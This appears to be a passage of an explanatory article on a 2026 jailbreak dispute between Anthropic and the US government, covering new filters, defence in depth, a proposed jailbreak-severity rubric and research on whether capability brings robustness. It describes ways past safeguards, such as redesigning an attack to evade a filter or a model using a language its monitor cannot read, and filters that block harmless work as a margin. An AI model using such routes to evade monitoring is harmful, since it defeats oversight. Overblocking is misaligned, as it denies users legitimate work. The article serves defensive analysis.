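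The government restored access in stages. On June 26, it approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

According to Lutnick's letter, as described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. These reported terms fall well short of requiring a model that nobody can jailbreak. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined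 the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The repair was fast, but the 99% figure covers only the reported technique. An attacker could redesign the technique to get past the new filter. Peng and colleagues' experiment with filters trained on a few observed attacks also left open whether those filters would stop attacks redesigned to evade them.

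### Making jailbreaks costly, visible and short-lived

Anthropic calls its approach "defence in depth", meaning several imperfect protections that work together. The model learns to refuse, filters check its conversations, and staff look for misuse afterwards. The company expects that people will find jailbreaks, probably including universal ones. It wants to keep them narrow, or make them so slow and difficult to produce that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely.

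The filters also block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filters may then get answers only to these requests. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this category. A wider margin offers more protection but blocks more legitimate work, and the filter that refuses everything is the extreme case.

Developers also have no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks are serious. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and its proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

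- **Capability gain:** how much more the attacker can do than with tools that are already widely available.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and how few attempts it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can obtain the technique.

These criteria separate whether a jailbreak exists from how much effort it takes and how much harm it does, which the two sides in June often treated as one question. But the first criterion compares a jailbroken model with whatever else is available, so a jailbreak counts as less serious when a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. That comparison is reasonable for one company deciding what to fix first, but if every company relied on it, the least careful one would lower the standard for all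 the others.

Anthropic now keeps all data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 conversations for 30 days, including data from business customers, to detect attacks, including those spread over many requests. Longer retention also reduces privacy, and Anthropic says the policy hurts its relations with customers.

Developers can rely less on filters if they restrict who can use a model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to organisations it trusts. OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it said this should not become the long-term default. Restricting access keeps out most attackers, but also many people who would use the model to defend their systems. It still depends on choosing the right organisations, as the argument over the South Korean company showed.

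The government has also gained a larger role in the process. Anthropic promised selected agencies early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so the agencies can run their own tests. It also promised to tell them about significant jailbreaks. Both Anthropic and OpenAI want a regular procedure for this. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reports.

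AISI describes the benefit of strong safeguards as a delay. The cost of building a model with any given ability tends to fall, so other developers will eventually offer that ability without good safeguards. Until then, governments and companies can prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that the government should focus on making computer systems harder to attack instead of policing models. More secure systems would also reduce the damage from a jailbreak nobody had noticed.

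Most of these measures fail once a developer releases a model's weights. Users can switch off its filters and cheaply train away its refusals, and the developer can't fix copies it no longer controls. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data still helps, although AISI found in October 2026 that this protection might not survive further training in protein models.

### Whether more capable models will resist

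Some people expect jailbreaks to disappear as models become more capable. Davies recalls that when he entered the field, it was common to think a cleverer model would understand the situation well enough that nobody could talk it into helping with something harmful. A more ambitious version of the argument concerns capable future models with stable goals of their own. Such models would have a reason to resist manipulation, even without special training, because almost any goal is harder to achieve if strangers can take control of your behaviour.

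The evidence so far only weakly supports this expectation. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of ability, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition run with Gray Swan AI. More capable models tended to resist slightly better, but differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2=0.097$). Davies attributes the large improvements, such as that from ten minutes to seven hours, to deliberate investment in filters and training.

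Greater ability in a model can also help an attacker. AISI gives the example of a model that can read a language or code that its monitoring filter cannot. This is a practical form of the mismatch in Ball and colleagues' proof.

Howe and colleagues' results are more favourable, since larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become robust. This suggests that capability may make safety training more effective without replacing it. FAR.AI's results can't separate the effect of capability from that of external defences, because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are highly capable and also have extensive defences around them. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, which suggests the company did not expect the model's own judgement to be enough.

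AISI's comparison covers models released up to October 2025, so resistance could still improve sharply in more capable models. But recognising manipulation would solve only part of the problem, because a security engineer and a criminal can ask a model to find the same flaw in the same program, in the same words and without any trick. However capable the model is, it can't tell from the request alone which of them is asking.
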